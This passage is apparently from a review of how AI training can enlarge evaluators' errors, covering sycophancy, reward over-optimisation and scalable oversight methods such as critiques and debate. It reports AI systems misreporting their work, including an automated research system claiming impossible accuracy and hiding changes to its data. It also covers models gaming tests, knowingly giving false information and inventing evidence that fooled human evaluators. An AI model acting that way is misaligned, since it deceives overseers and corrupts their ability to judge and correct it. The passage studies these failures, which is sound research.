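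Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm a description of what the evaluator could see and what they believed. In small simulations, the corrected algorithm found the best action in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. The comparisons contained enough information to recover the true rewards in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA one. A successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices can't show how much they would mind the suppression. The correction also needs an accurate description of the evaluator's beliefs, which differ from person to person and are hard to write down for anything more complicated than a log.

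The theory assumes idealised evaluators who weigh the possibilities consistently and make only random mistakes. It also assumes that the agent can't directly control what they see. But many language models report on their own work, so an evaluator may learn about that work only from the model being evaluated.

### Papers without their laboratory notes

An automated research paper is a report of this kind. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that choose experiments, run them and write up the results. They gave both systems an invented problem, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither could have seen the answer in its training data.

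In one test in Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the data used for the final score. A method that had learned the rule perfectly should therefore score about 80% or 70%. The study's first version, which lists every run, shows that the AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs and 97.48% in another. It had not trained on the test data. In these runs it often used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and its finished paper did not always mention this.

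Both systems also chose which results to develop or report partly by looking at the final test scores. To show this, the researchers swapped the test scores within sets of five experiments, so that the experiment with the weakest training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that experiment before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Choosing results this way can make a useless method look successful by chance. If each of 20 useless methods has a 5% chance of a good test score, there is a 64% chance that at least one will score well, and a reader who sees only that method can't tell that 19 others were tried.

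Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could find such flaws by auditing research projects. Half of the projects contained the flaw in question, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the manuscript, and 81.5% when it also had the code and a record of each step.

The 2025 version reports an overall improvement from 51.4% to 74.0% and gives separate results for each flaw. The records helped most with data leakage, where a system trains on the data meant for its final test, raising accuracy from 45.5% to 80.0%. Even with the records, the auditor flagged 30% of the projects that did not contain this flaw.

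The size of the accuracy gap depends partly on which flaws the researchers included in the test. Some flaws rarely or never occurred naturally, so the researchers planted them. For data leakage, they edited the code and records of existing projects. If the manuscript stayed the same, no one could have found the flaw by reading it. Real leakage may also leave no trace in a paper. The results don't show how well human reviewers would do, although people can't find information that isn't in the manuscript either.

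### Confidence and agreement

Evaluators can see all the relevant text and still misjudge it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier studies in which people accepted flawed answers that were assertive or long, or that agreed with the user.

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models answer in more and less assertive styles, and asked people to mark the errors. People tended to miss more factual errors in the assertive answers. The researchers also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. An evaluator who checks every claim wouldn't be affected by tone, but checking takes time. A confident tone is often a reasonable sign that a person knows the subject, but a language model can produce that tone without the knowledge.

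Agreement with the user causes a similar problem, usually called *sycophancy*. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed human preference data and found that evaluators were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The first finding came from ordinary data, but Wen and colleagues point out that the second came from a study in which the prompt explicitly told the model to deceive the participants.

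A model that agrees with its users is right whenever they are. Suppose that users are right about 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and approve of any answer that matches their own. A model that always agrees gets 100% approval and is right 80% of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time, independently of the users, matches them on only 77% of the questions. Ranking the models by approval therefore puts the less accurate one far above the more accurate one. Independent evaluators could avoid this if they don't share the users' views.

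On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

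OpenAI's automatic evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show whether they like it for a bad reason. The case is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and its explanation came afterwards and not from an experiment.

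### What happened to evaluators after training

The studies of confidence and agreement show that evaluators have weaknesses, but not that ordinary training leads models to exploit them. Wen and colleagues tested whether it does by having people judge a model's responses, before and after RLHF, to questions with known answers.

One task was reading comprehension, with questions from the QuALITY dataset. Each question comes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words). The researchers reduced the four possible answers to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an answer and argued for it, and the evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage available. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students.

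In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem from APPS, a set of difficult programming exercises. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program on tests they wrote themselves. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, an average of 34.

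The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. For the first, they used a reward model fitted to human judgements of arguments about this kind of question, and the people judging had no time limit. For the second, they used a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people write prompts and compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they used a substitute, described below.

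Evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training, and no evaluator saw the same question twice. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counted only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, the rate could change just because training changed which questions the model got wrong.

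| | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, although the models were hardly more often correct. In the first row, they ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Evaluators' errors rose by 15.6 points while approvals rose by only 6, so if the model's accuracy stayed the same, evaluators must have rejected more correct answers as well as approving more wrong ones.

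The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in the first row, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the results. The evaluators also kept trying. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is the best evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

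### How the wrong answers got past them

The reading model made up evidence for wrong answers both before and after training, but training made the fabrications more convincing. One question was what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. The original model supported the wrong answer, that publishers would gain money, with vague reasoning about costs. The trained model supported it with quotations full of precise economic figures, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The figures were about the British and Australian economies, so they wouldn't have shown that publishers gain money even if they had been genuine.

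The trained model also contradicted itself less. Before training, it sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other, so evaluators could easily tell that something was wrong. Greater consistency removed this warning sign without making the answer any more likely to be right.

Evaluators wrote three to five tests for each program. The trained model's programs often passed all of them, while incorrect programs from the original model usually failed the first. In one example, both models' programs were wrong, but evaluators caught only the original model's, even though it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. The programs contained fewer of the common mistakes that experienced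 programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

### How far the experiment goes

The experiment depended heavily on its time limits. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need about 15 minutes for one of the passages, and the evaluators had three minutes. Even before training, they were wrong more than 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers. The reading result therefore applies to evaluators who can't check most of the evidence, and a longer limit might have made the effect much smaller. The ten-minute limit for the programs was more reasonable, and evaluators there started with an error rate of 31.3%. But that group had only ten people, and the increase in their errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

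The programming model also never trained on human judgements. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot study that people checked programs with a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest benchmark tests for each problem. This reward was a reasonable proxy for the evaluators' verdicts, correlating with them at 0.59, nearly as closely as the verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The result therefore came from an automatic check with low coverage, much like the lenient software tests that give full marks to unfinished code, and people were misled because their own checks had the same gap.

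The results on confidence are less reliable than the error rates. After the model was trained, evaluators were more often completely certain that a wrong answer in the reading task was right. In the programming task, evaluators who claimed to be certain earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one, while those who said they were unsure earned $2. Someone guessing would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues designed the payments to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the confidence scores as probabilities.

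The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and date from 2023. Larger models might mislead people more skilfully, or they might mislead them less often because they solve these problems correctly. The evaluators also gave only a yes-or-no verdict on a single answer. Wen and colleagues suggest testing whether other kinds of feedback, such as more detailed comments, are more reliable, and whether the evaluators' skill affects the outcome. These are reasons not to apply the percentages to current systems, but they don't change the main finding that approval can rise while accuracy stays flat under a widely used reward signal.

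### Persuading people is a different skill

More recent models are clearly better at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

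The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the policies and spent about eight hours on paid research. They moved opinion 8.3 points compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject. AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. In a later experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers.

These experiments did not test whether people could be made to accept a false answer. Participants rated policies, which have no correct rating, and were not evaluating the AI system's work. Someone who changes their mind after hearing good arguments has not been deceived. The researchers also instructed the AI systems to persuade, using a strategy based on providing information. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, did not ask their models to persuade anyone, and they measured whether evaluators got the answer wrong.

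AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come largely from how much information it can supply in a short conversation. In the first experiment, the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on the system that beat them. An evaluator with a fixed amount of time faces the same imbalance, because a model can add a claim in a second that may take several minutes to check. Testing whether evaluators accept more errors for this reason would require a separate experiment with answers known to be right or wrong.

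### Misleading without intending to

None of these failures requires an intent to deceive, although the word "deception" usually implies one. The definition of deceptive inflation refers only to a policy's rewards and the evaluator's errors, not to what the policy represents or wants. If a misleading behaviour first appears by accident and evaluators rate it highly, training can make it more common.

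Lang and colleagues treat intentional deception as a separate subject. They cite OpenAI's safety report on o1, a model that reasons in text before it answers. The report describes cases in which o1 knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important. The model's reasoning may reveal such deception, but the robot hand had no such reasoning to inspect.

Wen and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to detect misleading programs from a model's internal activity. The method they used had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger. On the model Wen and colleagues trained, an improved version of the method was not much better than guessing. A better detector might have worked. It is also possible that a model that has learned to write programs that pass easy tests does not represent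 its wrong programs any differently from its right ones, so there would be no hidden knowledge of the error to detect.

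## How does training enlarge the evaluators' errors?

An evaluator can be right about nearly every output of an untrained system and still provide a poor training signal. Training moves the system towards whatever the evaluator scores highly, including bad outputs that the evaluator overrates. Those outputs can therefore be rare when the evaluator is tested but become common after training.

### What a judge's approval is worth

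The simplest form of training is selection, which keeps the outputs that a judge accepts and discards the rest. Suppose that a share $q$ of outputs is good, and that the judge accepts good outputs at rate $t$ and bad ones at rate $f$, the false positive rate. The share of accepted outputs that are good is then

$$\frac{qt}{qt + (1-q)f}$$

A judge with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$ accepts 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones. If half of the outputs are good, 95% of the accepted ones are good. If only one in a hundred is good, as might happen on a very hard task, then out of 10,000 outputs the judge accepts 90 of the 100 good ones and 495 of the 9,900 bad ones, so only 15% of the accepted outputs are good.

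Generating more answers doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be good. On the hard task, a system that keeps generating answers until the judge accepts one needs about 17 attempts on average, and the accepted answer still has only a 15% chance of being good. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes the same point about software tests and model judges, where more computing power can't separate false positives from true positives.

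Repeated selection helps as long as $t$ and $f$ stay the same. If the system learns to produce outputs in the proportions that the judge accepted, each round multiplies the ratio of good outputs to bad ones by $t/f$, which is 18 here. If one output in a hundred is good at the start, the share of good outputs rises to 15% after one round, 77% after two and 98% after three.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar result for GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. In their model, bad answers die out if $t$ is greater than $f$ and take over if $t$ is smaller. Errors that leave $t$ above $f$ only slow the process down. Late in training, multiplying the number of steps by ten cuts the share of bad answers by a factor of 100 if the judge never rejects a good answer, and by a factor of 10 if it sometimes does. When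 the researchers trained a small model to write Python and corrupted its rewards at random, training switched from raising accuracy to lowering it near $t = f$, as predicted.

A judge with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$ exceeds this standard, but Rad and colleagues note that both rates may drift as the policy changes.

### Mistakes that the system can learn

The 5% is an average over all bad outputs. Suppose that half of the outputs are good and that 4% of the bad ones are so convincing that the judge always accepts them, while it accepts only about 1% of the others. The average is still 5%, but repeated selection now goes differently:

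| Rounds of selection | Good outputs | Bad outputs that the judge accepts ($f$) | All outputs that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 48% |
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 89% |
| 10 | 90% | 100% | 91% |
| 30 | 51% | 100% | 95% |
| 50 | 11% | 100% | 99% |

Selection improves the outputs at first by removing the obvious failures almost at once. The only bad outputs left are convincing ones, which the judge accepts slightly more often than good outputs (100% against 90%), so they slowly replace the good outputs while approval keeps rising. If the judge accepted both at 90%, the share of good outputs would settle at about 96%. The damage comes from bad outputs that score better than good ones, even if they make up only 2% of outputs at the start.

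Wen and colleagues measured such a rise in $f$ in human evaluators after RLHF. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same in AI-written research, where training for human approval would leave mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed check, and recommends remeasuring a judge's error rates whenever the model changes.

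*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, concludes that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they also lower final accuracy if the training budget is fixed. False positives that a policy can learn to trigger may stop progress or reverse it, sometimes even when the error rate starts low. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this with hand-designed error patterns on a fairly simple task, and found that neither the overall error rate nor $t - f$ predicted the outcome well.

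Training doesn't always make an evaluator's errors more common, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on software tests that let some faulty programs through, and found that the share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat or fell. In one run, though, close to half of the leaked reward still went to programs with real bugs. These were concentrated on a predictable set of tasks, so the average looked harmless.

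### Over-optimisation curves

*Over-optimisation* means training a model so hard on an imperfect reward, such as a reward model's score, that it gets worse at the intended task while the reward rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of it in language models.

Measuring over-optimisation takes far more labels than the researchers could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the human evaluators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

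They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is the average of $\ln(\pi/\rho)$ over the new policy's answers, where $\pi$ is the probability of an answer now and $\rho$ its probability at the start. Ziegler and colleagues had used the same logarithm as a penalty. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score followed these curves:

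$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the score improves, and $\beta$ sets how fast further optimisation reduces the gains. Both depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak comes at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. It would take about 200 billion answers to cancel the whole gain, so best-of-n rarely gets that far. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced.

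Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They suggest that independent noise in the proxy score lowers $\alpha$ but still lets the true score rise. If the true score and the noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, for instance, half of any gain in the proxy score is real and half is noise. They attribute most of $\beta$, the coefficient that accounts for the true score falling, to the policy leaving the range of behaviour on which the reward model was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

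Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed where the gold score peaked. A KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early, since the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was no higher with the penalty than without it. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

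Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the evaluators' own errors. The gold model is right by definition, so the curves show only the harm caused by the reward model's errors. If the gold scores came from the people who were fooled when the robot hand hovered in front of the object, the hovering would count as a success.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits results from methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and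 model sizes.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that training allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the fit was close. If the rule holds, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the highest achievable gain by only about 41%, and $K$ should grow with the logarithm of $M$, since optimising harder than that risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The trend held even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. But a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several of the tests, and nobody has yet checked the rule with human preferences.

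### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on outputs from the system as it was before training. Suppose a reward model scores outputs from 0 to 1 and is almost exactly right, except that it gives the top score to one kind of worthless answer. If the original system produces that answer once in 100,000 attempts, the average error is about 0.00001, and a test on 10,000 outputs has a 90% chance of including no such answer.

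A policy trained to maximise this reward should produce the worthless answer every time. Its *regret*, the difference between its true reward and that of the best possible policy, is then close to the maximum of 1. Best-of-n, which keeps the attempt that the reward model scores highest, returns the worthless answer whenever it appears among the n attempts. This happens 0.01% of the time with 10 attempts and 63% of the time with 100,000.

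A learned reward function with a low average error on the data can still lead to a bad policy, because the average gives little weight to outputs that are rare before training, and optimisation can make those outputs common. Lukas Fluri and colleagues called this an *error–regret mismatch* in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024).

More data of the same kind may not solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that ordinary RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data, because the data come from the original model rather than the one being trained. Researchers who evaluate reward models therefore distinguish a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test from the performance of the policy trained on its reward, as *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes.

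### Why rare, very large errors are worse

An error's effect on training also depends on its size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper models the learned reward as the true value of an output plus an error, and examines whether a KL penalty can keep training safe.

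How training enlarges the evaluators' errors depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. It falls at least exponentially in a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal distribution, and more slowly in a *heavy-tailed* one, where very large errors are rare but can still occur in practice.

For example, suppose that the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $1/x^3$, a heavy-tailed distribution. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion outputs. If a policy produces such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least 10, and its KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.15. If the errors exceed a million, one in 100,000 outputs is enough for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. The policy has hardly changed and its outputs are no better, but its reward is far higher. If the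 errors followed a standard normal distribution, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of outputs would require a divergence of about 5,000.

When errors are heavy-tailed, with rare but huge ones, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and becoming no more useful. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes the policy's true value grow without limit. Frequent small errors still waste part of the optimisation.

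The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. The researchers also searched for text that would earn an extreme reward. Using the best result 1% of the time would have added 13.35 to the KL divergence and raised the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and even light tails don't rule out over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found plenty of it, and Kwa and colleagues think this happened because real errors aren't independent of quality. Capping the reward would prevent the catastrophe, but it causes another problem where extreme outcomes really occur. A trading system with a capped reward would be penalised no more for an enormous loss than for a large one.

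Sycophancy shows how a few extreme scores can change the direction of training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the known solution to reward maximisation with a KL penalty, which multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ the strength of training. Training makes agreement with a user's false belief more common exactly when answers that agree have a higher average $e^{\lambda r}$ than answers that correct it.

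Suppose the original model agrees with the user half the time and corrects the user the other half. Every correction earns a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing answers earn 0 and 1% earn 10. Corrections have a higher average reward (1 against 0.1), so gentle training with $\lambda = 0.1$ reduces agreement slightly, to 48%. With $\lambda = 1$, the model agrees 99% of the time because training strongly favours the few agreeing answers that earn 10. A developer who tried gentle training first would have concluded that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

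Training can't amplify an answer that the original model never gives. Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that training changes behaviour very little when the model is already nearly certain to correct the user. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and predicted which way the model's behaviour would change.

### Written objectives and a judge who can be asked again

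All of this also applies to automated evaluation. The selection formula holds for a software test, with $f$ as the share of faulty programs that pass. Kwa and colleagues recall an agent in a racing game that earned a high score without completing the course, because its written reward allowed it. Current language models also exploit tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

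When a system exploits a loophole in a formula, the formula keeps rewarding that behaviour until somebody rewrites the formula. With human evaluation, developers can instead ask people to judge the new behaviour, as Ibarz and colleagues did in their Atari experiments.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this is worth. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final true score rises by

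$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from eight to sixteen. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, and it does not account for losses from random noise in $\alpha$.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF with small language models and a simulated labeller. In each of four rounds, the labeller compared answers from the latest policy, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but for most variants the improvements slowed after the third, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original model was safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often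 failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

Like Gao and colleagues' gold model, the simulated labeller was right by definition, so each round of its labels could only improve the reward model. Human evaluators can be wrong, and they judge harder cases each round because the latest policy's mistakes are the ones evaluators missed earlier. Evaluators who can't tell a hovering hand from a real grasp will approve the hovering hand again in the next round.

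## Can evaluators be helped to judge what they cannot judge alone?

The lines OpenAI added to the videos of the robot hand gave evaluators new information about depth. If OpenAI had instead given them a second AI model's answer about whether the hand was holding the object, they would have had to trust that model, with no way to tell whether it was right. This difference matters in training, because a system that learns to fool the second model also fools the evaluators who trust it. Both kinds of help belong to *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are.

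### Critiques that point to a flaw

A model can write a critique of an output to help an evaluator who is short of time or doesn't know where to look for flaws. This method relies on a point from the debate between John Wentworth and his critics, that flaws are often hard to find but easy to confirm.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether critiques written by language models could help people find flaws in short summaries. They trained the models to imitate human critiques. Evaluators who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws, and the critiques also helped with summaries that people had deliberately made misleading. However, the models failed to describe some flaws that they could detect.

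In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model, the critic, to point out errors in code. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critic's comments to human ones 63% of the time. But the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

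False reports do less harm when the evaluator can check them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs contain a serious bug, and a critic flags 160 of these along with 240 sound programs. Only 40% of its warnings are right. If each warning names an input that supposedly makes the program fail, a reviewer can run the program on that input and dismiss the false warnings. A reviewer who can't check the warnings and believes them all will reject 30% of the sound programs.

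A newer approach lets the model that wrote an answer reply to criticism of it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solves a problem, another criticises the solution in at most 150 words, the first responds, and a judge decides. The judge is also a model, since RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. This training led to less reward hacking than ordinary AI feedback did, but this result doesn't show that the exchange would help a human judge.

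### Debate between two models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner, which receives the reward. Each side therefore gains by exposing the other's mistakes, including ones the judge would have missed.

Debate can also reduce how much the judge has to check. Suppose an argument has 20 steps and a judge is right about each step 95% of the time, independently. The judge will get all 20 right only 36% of the time. If the debaters agree on 19 steps and dispute one, the judge needs to get only that step right. This requires a debater who can find the faulty step, but some long arguments contain an error that neither debater can find.

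Experiments with human judges have had mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023, when they let human debaters quote from a story that the judge hadn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in 2024 and reported 88% accuracy for human judges, compared with 60% for people who had no help.

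In the successful experiments, the debaters could show the judge passages from the hidden story, and a genuine quotation gave the judge new evidence whichever side supplied it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debates without a hidden text in 2024. Their judges, which were weaker AI models, didn't consistently do better with debate than when they answered directly.

More recent studies have tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it correctly 70.1% of the time with debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners.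 About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, but stayed roughly the same with consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit. The debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing alone would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points. With roughly 100 judges in each experiment, 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, gave a better result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence was also more informative than in the BIRD robot ratings. Judges at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges.

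AI judges didn't reliably benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also cite a study in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning while the debaters learned to exploit their AI judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods in four games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill. Every method succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger.

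### When the judge knows what the model thinks

Debates usually hide which answer the model would have given on its own, but an evaluator normally sees the answer under review. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people in the evaluator's position. Their 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an older OpenAI model, which they knew was right most of the time, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers.

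People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time with the model's help, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but also less willing to follow it in general. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that may be noise.

Each participant faced one question that the model had previously got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model had given the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. So some people detected errors, but too few to make up for the correct answers that people rejected.

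Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more encouraging 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people who talked to a model did better than both the model alone and people working alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when the conversation lasted more than one turn. They may have done well partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy requires no skill at judging the model, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

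### Splitting the work into parts

For work that is too long or technical for a person to judge whole, Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*:

1. Developers train a helper on a narrow task that people can judge without assistance.
2. The helper assists people in judging a more capable system, which trains on their feedback.
3. That system helps people judge the next one, and the process repeats.

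One proposed example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and people can train the helpers by judging much shorter outputs. OpenAI's labellers used a simple version of this when they compared summaries of summaries instead of reading whole books.

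Each helper's task must be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge, and together the helpers' tasks must cover everything that matters. If no helper checks whether a story's plot is original, training may improve the qualities that are checked at the expense of originality. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide up an evaluation while another looks for what the proposal leaves out.

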